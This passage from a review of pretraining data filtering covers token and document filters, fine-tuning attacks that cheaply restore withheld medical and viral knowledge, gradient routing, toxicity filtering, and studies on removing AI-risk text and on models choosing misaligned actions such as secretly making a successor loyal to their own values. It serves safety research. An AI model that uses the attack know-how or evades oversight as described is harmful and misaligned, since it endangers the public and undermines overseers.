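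The paper measures how much medical knowledge a filter removes by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model with tokens removed, the estimate was less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

These factors can be converted into model sizes. Each model's training text was proportional to its parameter count, so computation grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter token-filtered model performed like an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The document-filtered model performed like one with about 330 million.

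The larger factor is less certain because it probably depends on extending the trend line for unfiltered models down to 22 million parameters, which is below the stated range. It also doesn't measure how hard the missing knowledge is to restore. The fine-tuning results below show that an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times as much computation to teach the model medicine.

By this measure, both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models. They also have to be applied from the start of training. When Rathi and Radford began masking only after 40% of training, the slowdown was around ten times smaller.

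### Answers to medical questions

Token filtering works by changing the loss on medical text, so using that loss to evaluate it somewhat favours the method. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the medical questions in MMLU and on one of the two exam sets, while scores on the retained subjects were equal for both methods.

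They then asked the models consumer health questions, such as how adults usually get botulism, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both this model and the one trained with removal discussed low temperatures, evidently because they had learned little about the word "cold" beyond its everyday meaning.

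The paper is inconsistent about the size of some effects. According to the main text, token filtering made the answers 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, but the caption of the figure showing these results gives factors of 3 and up to 20. The main text also reports no noticeable loss on the retained subjects, while the caption for the multiple-choice results reports slightly lower performance in biology. A small loss in biology is more plausible, because biology shares so much vocabulary with the filtered subject. These differences don't change the direction of the result, but the factors are best treated as approximate.

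### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains the finished model until text from the withheld domain produces activations close to a random vector, while the activations for other text stay much the same. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's.

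At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to get there. Loss masking needed 3 times as many and removal 13 times as many, so removal needed almost 9 times as many as document filtering (13 / 1.5). The introduction gives removal's advantage over RMU as 10 times, another small inconsistency. The RMU model started with a far higher loss than the others, but most of the difference vanished within a few steps, as is usual after unlearning.

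In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a smaller advantage. They mainly studied a way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, but they also trained models with token removal for comparison. The table shows how many medical tokens each of these models needed relative to a document-filtered model of the same size, and how much worse both kinds of filtered model did on biology questions than an unfiltered one.

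| Parameters (millions) | Token removal, relative tokens | Document filter plus RMU, relative tokens | Biology loss added by document filter | Biology loss added by token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

RMU does better here than document filtering alone because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models already trained on document-filtered data, whereas Rathi and Radford treated the two methods as alternatives. Token removal jumps in the last row partly because the filter removed 20% of tokens at that size, compared with 15% at the others.

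The biology columns complicate the case for token filtering, which did about twice as much damage as document filtering to both biology and medicine. For both filters, the added loss on biology questions was between a quarter and about a third of the added loss on medical ones. Rathi and Radford's sweep compared the filters at equal medical loss, which this comparison does not, so it doesn't refute them. It does suggest that a developer who filters tokens hard enough to remove more medicine should expect to lose more biology as well.

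The attacks needed little data in absolute terms. The largest token-filtered model in the table reached the unfiltered model's loss after training on about 230,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of two novels.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may want a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and also declines to discuss the subject instead of inventing an answer. Filtering might make refusal harder to achieve, as Maini and colleagues found with unsafe pages and other researchers found with toxic text.

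Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse the consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests normally. On new questions, the model trained with removal refused medical requests about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical requests slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, but it did better in a second version of the test, where the models only had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

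Rathi and Radford propose that refusal training is easy for the filtered model because it only requires separating tokens the model has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Toxicity is different because the individual words of a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. This account would also fit the poor result for document filtering, which leaves medical words scattered through the remaining pages, so medicine is neither familiar nor wholly new to the model. The paper doesn't test this explanation for document filtering.

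If the explanation is right, a token-filtered model should be able to recognise medicine in general but not distinguish one medical field from another. The researchers tested this by training linear classifiers on the internal activations of their 61-million-parameter models. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text about equally well whichever data the model had been trained on. They were substantially worse at separating neurology from infectious disease with the token-filtered models than with the unfiltered or document-filtered ones. A developer could therefore train a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while answering those about headaches.

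### Errors in the labels

The classifier disagrees with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels contain mistakes of their own. To measure how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share r of the classifier's decisions. With an original accuracy a, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

because a decision is now correct if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and got flipped. With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. The first few errors did the most harm. Filtering became much less effective as the error rate began to rise, then levelled off once the labels were already poor.

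A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags anything faintly medical. If this removes 99% of the medical tokens and 40% of the rest, a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from the remaining 60%. In tests with up to 521 million parameters, lower thresholds brought models closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere as model size increased. They also made every model worse overall, so the developer needs enough compute to train a larger model to compensate.

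Coarse labels did less damage than random ones. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of the text around it, and trained token classifiers on the result. The filters were only slightly less effective, although the gap widened somewhat with model size. They also trained larger classifiers on the output of much smaller, less accurate ones. The larger token classifier outperformed the smaller one, but the larger document classifier did worse than the smaller one. These results matter for subjects where no autoencoder has suitable features.

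Better labels won't solve two remaining problems. The labels came from language models far more capable than the ones being trained, and a company building the world's most capable model has no such labeller. The classifier also detects medical knowledge, whereas the developer wants to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine. Some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning anything medical, and the filter would not remove it.

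### Gradient routing: confining knowledge instead of deleting it

Loss masking stops a flagged token from changing any of the model's parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024) generalises this by letting the developer choose which parameters each token or document may change. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the withheld domain, directs the updates from that domain's data to that part, and deletes the part when training ends.

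Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that sorts the training text into three groups:

- **Text labelled as withheld.** The whole network reads it, but training changes only the reserved part.
- **Text labelled as retained.** The reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- **Text without a confident label.** Training proceeds as usual and can change everything.

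At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method is attractive because withheld text that nobody has labelled still mostly changes the reserved part of the network. Suppose a page on cell biology lands in the third group. The reserved part already contains most of what the network has learned about cells, so it contributes heavily to predicting the page and receives most of the resulting changes. The original paper called this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked for it in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the withheld domain. Even without any steering, Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did.

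They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, went unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If a data filter had missed the same 144 million tokens, the model would have learned from all of them. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

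In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, with biology as the withheld domain. They compared routing with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its performance on the neighbouring subjects fell between theirs. It seems to have learned some chemistry and medicine from articles that the strict filter deleted, while picking up less of the biology in them than the weakly filtered model did. Routing also reduced general performance slightly. The paper equates this loss with wasting some of the training computation, and puts the share at 5% in one section and 6% in another.

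Routing made the knowledge no harder to restore than strict filtering did. The routed and strictly filtered models each needed about 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU. Some of routing's resistance may reflect its poorer general performance, since a weakly filtered model with equally poor general performance relearned biology at about the same rate.

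Routing is practical for a developer who wants to give trusted users the full model, because a single training run produces versions with and without the reserved part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to four subjects in one model, each with its own removable parameters. Filtering would require training a separate model for each combination of subjects. For token filtering, Rathi and Radford suggest training the public version first, then training it further on the withheld text for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer, since most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.

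The evidence for routing comes mostly from small models, and Shilov and colleagues measured only loss because their models were too weak to answer questions about dangerous subjects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion before. But it left the pretrained network fixed and routed what the models learned in later training into small added modules, so it doesn't show whether routing can contain knowledge acquired during pretraining at that size. The filters in the Wikipedia test removed whole articles, so that test didn't compare routing with token filtering. A direct comparison would show whether absorption is worth the extra computation when the filter is already precise. Glarou and Jaggi list a test of Shilov and colleagues' method as future work.

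## How withheld knowledge comes back

A filter controls only what a model learns in pretraining. Afterwards, somebody can train the model on the missing subject or put the missing facts in its prompt. The model may also infer some of those facts from related text that the filter kept. Researchers have studied further training most closely, but their results seem hard to reconcile. One filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens of further training, while another had not fully caught up after 305 million.

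### Training against the subject

The lower figure comes from Glarou and Jaggi, whose DETER method puts the removed documents to use. They withheld medicine from models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, using a document filter that removed 20% of the training text. Each model trained normally on the remaining text. After every 50 steps, it also took one step that made it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

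θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(retained text)

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(medical text)

where ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. The ordinary steps in between limit the damage to other subjects. The method adds about 2% to the computation, and a third to a half to the memory that training needs.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

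| Parameters (millions) | Tokens needed, filter only (millions) | Tokens needed, filter and suppression (millions) | Ratio | Biology loss added by filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 1.01 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.1 | 0.73 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.5 | 0.70 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.4 | 0.59 |

At the largest model size, suppression made relearning take 20 times as many tokens. It added 0.59 to the loss on biology questions, compared with 0.44 for the filter alone. Suppression did less harm to biology at this size than at smaller ones, perhaps partly because the largest model was trained with a gentler setting (c = 3 instead of 5).

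A high medical loss after pretraining was a poor predictor of how long the protection would last. Training uses running averages of past updates to guide the next one, and the method works best when the ordinary and opposing steps have separate averages. After pretraining with shared averages, a 224-million-parameter model had a medical loss 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 with separate averages. But nearly all the extra loss vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the model relearned medicine sooner than it did with separate averages. Sharing also did enormous damage to the model's performance in biology.

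The evidence has limits. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and even the most resistant one needed only 2.09 million tokens, equal to 0.01% of its pretraining total.

### 100,000 tokens or 300 million

The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models was about 3,000 times as long as the one that was enough for Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model.

| | Medicine, filter only | Medicine, filter and suppression | Biological threats, filter only |
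|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 20.6 billion | 20.6 billion | 550 billion |
| Further training tokens | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 305 million |
| Share of pretraining | 0.0005% | 0.010% | 0.055% |
| Outcome | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | Still scored below the unfiltered model on questions |

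The attack ended after 305 million tokens. Full recovery would have taken more training, if it was possible at all with those papers.

How recovery was measured probably explains much of the difference. Loss on medical papers covers every token, including the ordinary phrases of scientific writing, so a model can lower it without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing their models on medical questions when the loss on papers reached the target. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model had made no progress on the questions. Its loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterward. The suppressed model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, which is still large.

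They also continued the attack on the 1.03-billion-parameter models to about 16 million tokens. The suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with only a filter, so some of its protection lasted well beyond the 2.09 million tokens in the table.

Model size explains less of the difference. If the tokens needed for recovery grew in proportion to the tokens used in pretraining, the larger model would need about 27 times as many, which leaves a factor of more than 100 unexplained. But for filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models became nine times larger.

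The withheld subject may matter too. Medicine is broad and shares much of its vocabulary with the biology that the filter kept, while questions about biological threats often depend on a particular specialised fact. Nobody has tested both subjects with the same model and measure, so the size of this effect is unknown. The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that restored each model fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their runs and warn that other attacks would probably do better.

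So the factor of 3,000 doesn't mean that one filter was 3,000 times better than the other. A fair comparison would require running each team's models on the other team's test.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

A filter can delete every document that states a fact and still leave the evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can piece such evidence together during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between a known city and a place identified only by a code such as "City 50337". Each distance puts the unknown place on a circle around a known city, and three such circles usually meet at only one point. No single statement reveals where the place is, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it.

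In this example, the unknown place was Paris. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. They could also use what they had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food, giving the correct dish a 57% probability when the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

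Four other tasks gave similar but uneven results. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions could often write down those functions. Models trained on single coin flips could tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time, though their absolute accuracy was low. Models did poorly when the training data mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested.

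When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it did worse and essentially failed at three of the five tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had made the inference during training, where a developer reading their answers could not observe it.

The city task is easier than recovering withheld science. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a new label to that information. A model trained on filtered data would have no such information about a withheld fact. The researchers also supplied about 5,000 examples per city in a dataset that contained nothing else. They thought models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that a real hazard would require.

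Other evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models have limited ability to combine facts from training into knowledge that the training data do not contain. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training data to interpret later examples. It also cites evidence that models can infer and describe the behaviour they are being trained to show.

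GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. A model that can reason at length before answering might also work out a missing fact from general chemistry or biology, but these experiments did not test for this. To prevent it by filtering, developers would have to remove the general science too.

### Protein models trained without viruses

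Protein language models offer a more direct test of what a model can learn from the data left after filtering. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and these models learn by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins, which made up 0.9% of the sequences.

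They measured a model's loss on hidden letters and how closely its ranking of mutations by effect matched the ranking from laboratory experiments called assays. The match is given as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much filtering changed both results for viral proteins.

| Parameters | Change in loss (nats) | Change in correlation, 31 viral assays |
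|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

For non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats and the correlation on 186 assays by less than 0.009. For viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on the viral assays rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones.

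Filtering affected some viruses more than others. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among the families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so there was more ability for filtering to remove.

Further training on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed only $47 to $79 of computation, even though it used roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole attack. The estimate excludes the cost of collecting the data, which is reasonable because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. At 650 million parameters, the further training also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had.

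Maiwald and colleagues also trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on assay results for non-viral proteins, which a filter for viruses would allow. Its correlation on viral assays rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. However, the unfiltered model was still 0.091 ahead after the same training. On other viral assays, whose proteins were not closely related to those in the training data, the gap closed by only 33%. Some of the gain may come from learning what mutation assays measure, which would help with any protein.

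When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from a 650-million-parameter model's training data, performance fell mainly on those families. The model did not readily generalize from one family to another, so limiting access to the sequences of the most dangerous viruses might work where filtering alone doesn't.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes an assessment of the 7-billion-parameter version by researchers from Scale AI, Princeton University and other institutions. After brief fine-tuning on related viruses, the model predicted sequences from human-infecting viruses about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its pretraining data. The fine-tuning took less than an hour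 on one graphics processor.

Two differences may explain why the Evo 2 result seems to conflict with the finding that protein models did not learn one viral family from another. The Evo 2 test measured transfer between species, which may resemble each other much more closely than separate families do. The models also process different kinds of sequence.

The assessment found useful information in Evo 2 even without fine-tuning. A simple predictor trained on the model's internal activations ranked the effects of viral mutations about as well as a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filter never really removed the harmful knowledge. The comparison is indirect, because the other model was smaller and was trained on proteins instead of DNA. Without an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare against, it isn't clear how much the filter removed. The predictor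 also learned from labelled examples, and the rest of its accuracy may have come from general patterns in the DNA that the filter kept.

The recovered ability was weak. Its correlation with measured mutation effects was around 0.2, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. Their virulence data covered only influenza A, so the results may not apply to other viruses. They still regard filtering as a useful first step that needs other protections.

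### Help from outside the model

A filtered model can also do well when a user or a search tool supplies the missing text, as the tests with paper abstracts showed. The same could happen with biological models. Some protein models look up related sequences while making a prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective for these.

A test score can rise without the knowledge having come back. O'Brien and colleagues tried an attack that alters a model's internal activations while leaving its parameters unchanged. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the answer options were hidden. They suspect that the attack raised scores through general tricks for picking the right option. Solved example questions in the prompt also helped the filtered models more than they helped models protected by circuit-breaking. Combining filtering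 with circuit-breaking removed this weakness.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, no longer accepts his team's argument that a model adds little for people who can find the right information themselves. By 2026, AI agents were automating his experiments and helping him greatly, even though he already knew how to code. A capable model can therefore help people a lot even when they already have access to the right information.

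### Filtering as one layer

O'Brien now warns that filtering alone doesn't make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing information in a prompt. He worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution and that his own paper made it look too effective. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve, so developers of open models need to invest in methods that resist tampering.

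The low cost of an attack supports his view. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of the attack on his models would cost about $50 in processor time for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw the copies if an attack succeeds.

There is still a good case for filtering before adding other protections. Glarou and Jaggi found that at 113 million parameters, suppression slowed relearning even without a filter, but combining the two gave much more resistance for the same loss of general performance. Without the filter, ordinary training keeps teaching the subject that the opposing steps are meant to suppress. They suggest this conflict could matter more in larger models, which may have room to keep the medical knowledge despite the suppression. They have not yet tested suppression with token filtering.

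A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can control further training and screen prompts and search results. Some harmful requests will probably get past the screening, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will be less able to help with them. O'Brien and colleagues add that resistance to tampering can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If the developer's testers cannot bring out a dangerous capability even by retraining the model, that makes it more likely that the capability is absent and not just suppressed.

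## Filtering toxic text and text about misaligned AI

Developers filter out text about biology or medicine to keep a model ignorant of the subject. A model that knows nothing about a virus can't explain how to grow it. Developers also filter text to change how a model behaves, for example by removing insults so that it won't insult people. Ignorance is less useful for this purpose, because a model that has read few insults may still write one and may be worse at recognising one.

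A behaviour is also harder to filter out of training data than a subject with its own vocabulary. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words and appears in novels and news reports as well as abusive forum posts.

### What toxicity filters cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered for toxicity to different degrees. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. The classifier was trained on forum comments that people had labelled as profane, insulting or threatening. The researchers then removed every document above the cutoff score chosen for each model.

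The researchers measured toxic output by giving the models prompts chosen to provoke it. They measured recognition of offensive text by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and testing it on new ones. The table shows the results for the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, relative to a model trained on all of it.

| Documents deleted | Text kept (%) | Change in toxic output (%) | Change in recognition (%) |
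|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 97.4 | −9.2 | −0.9 |
| Score above 0.7 | 90.8 | −18.1 | −1.0 |
| Score above 0.5 | 80.7 | −26.7 | −1.6 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.1 | −31.1 | −2.7 |
| Any word on a list of banned words | 70.7 | −28.0 | −1.6 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output. It also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, though this effect was much smaller. The loss grew as the filter became stricter, and fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for it. The list of banned words had about the same effect as the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, but deleted 29% of the text instead of 19%.

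On C4, the collection of web text, the strictest filter also lowered scores by an average of 2.7% on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues point out that the smaller dataset may explain this. However, when they instead deleted the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, the model was 1.7% better than the unfiltered one at answering questions and 1.4% better at recognising toxicity, although its toxic output rose by 15.6%. One possible reason for the improvements is that toxic documents are often well written. In the Pile, books stood out for their profanity and sexual content but also scored highly for quality.

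### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues did not train their models to be polite after pretraining, as developers of chat models now do. Li, Chen and colleagues studied pretraining and this later training together in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They suspected that a model pretrained on more toxic text would be easier to correct.

Their reasoning starts from the way a language model represents concepts, which is roughly as directions in its internal activations. A model has more concepts than independent directions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i as

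Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for, say, informal speech. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for informal speech, so the correction damages something harmless. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push would do much less damage. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four numbers, rare patterns overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them.

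For the main experiment, they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose content they treated as almost entirely toxic, in steps of 5% from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained each version twice.

To measure how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. Each classifier had to separate toxic sentences from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher when the model's training data was 25% 4chan text than when it contained none, but more heads reached high accuracy. Those heads matter for steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model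 writes.

The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. A higher loss on ordinary web text means the correction damaged the model's general ability more.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
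| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. Its score of 2.6 came with a large drawback, because strong steering made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is better evidence, because it left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the clean one, with much less harm to text prediction.

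The benefit of adding toxic text peaked at about 10%. Above that proportion, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. With training on preferred answers, the best proportion was 15% on one set of prompts and 10% on another, but the two proportions gave almost the same results. Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to vary and advise developers to find it by experiment.

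They also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. They used only 200 prompts, so this difference between the models could be due to chance.

The result depends on the steering staying in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. Maini and colleagues' experiment with unsafe web pages is consistent with Li and colleagues' main result, since deleting the pages from the training data made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests after further fine-tuning.

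Developers still filter such text and then correct the model as well. After filtering Beam's pretraining data, Reflection trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and distilled its behaviour into the final model. Li and colleagues' work raises the possibility that filtering makes the later correction harder, but they used a 1-billion-parameter model, and the result may not hold for one of Beam's size.

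### The case for removing AI research

Some researchers also worry about text that describes AI systems. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 blog post, argues that a misaligned model would need a lot of specific knowledge to escape detection. It would have to know that it is an AI in training, roughly how training works, what its overseers reward, and how to tell a test from real use. If developers look for deception by examining internal activations, the model would also have to know that such methods exist.

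Much of this information is on the internet, and the post's author doubts that a model could work it out from nothing. The simplest version of the proposal is to remove machine-learning papers and the main forums for discussing AI risk from the training data. The author estimates that this would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material and might make models much safer while barely reducing their general capability.

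The post answers several objections:

- **Safety researchers want AI models to help with their work, so the models need this knowledge.** The author suggests pretraining without it, testing whether the model is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on safety research under close supervision. Details of the tests themselves would stay out even then.
- **Machine-learning papers may improve reasoning in general, as computer code seems to.** The author doubts that the effect is large, especially for the forums, which make up a tiny part of a modern training set.
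- **A very capable model could infer what is missing.** The author accepts that this may be true, but considers the filter cheap enough to be worth trying.

The first answer is only partly convincing, because fine-tuning on safety research would restore the knowledge that, in the author's argument, made the model dangerous. Safety would then depend entirely on the test done before fine-tuning. In the comments, one reader objected that deleting entire sites was too crude and suggested using a language model to find a narrower set of topics to remove, such as how developers will test for deception. The author agreed that a more targeted filter was possible.

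This proposal is a form of knowledge filtering, like removing text about virology. Text about AI could also affect how a model behaves. If most stories about AI describe machines that deceive people, a model asked to act as an AI might imitate those machines.

### Training on examples of good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this second possibility. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their baseline started from the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues. The last 50 billion tokens came from higher-quality text and included practice with multiple-choice questions.

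Their filter deleted any document containing certain terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also deleted documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills" or "manipulates". The researchers chose the terms to catch all 230 example documents about hostile AI or other non-human minds while deleting less than 10% of the data. The filter removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text, including many harmless documents.

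For other models, the researchers left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These were articles, lecture transcripts, stories and other texts in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI does what its developers would want in one set of documents but not in the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and generated thousands of synthetic documents about the situation in each. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the result after further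 training to follow instructions and behave safely, when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant.

| Training data | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) | Article questions after later training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
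| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.6 |

The researchers presented each pair of actions in both orders, so a model that guessed or always chose the first option would score 50%. The rise from 44.7% to 50.8% brought the model close to chance and is weak evidence that it had learned to prefer bad actions. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which may explain part of the gap between it and the filtered model.

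The models that received bad examples at the end provide stronger evidence. After training on an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, they chose the misaligned action about 70% of the time, far above chance. The effect extended to the textbook questions.

Good examples reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 44.7% to 9.2%, while filtering reduced them only to 30.9%. Using both reduced them to 4.2%. After later training, the rates were 12.4% with good examples alone and 10.6% with both. When the prompt contained only the question and instructions for answering, using both did slightly worse than using good examples alone.

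Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never encountered an AI making such decisions. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they teach both what the harmful action is and why to avoid it. A personality test supports this explanation. When told that it was an AI, the filtered model scored closer to chance than the unfiltered one, so its scores for traits such as narcissism were higher.

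### What survived later training

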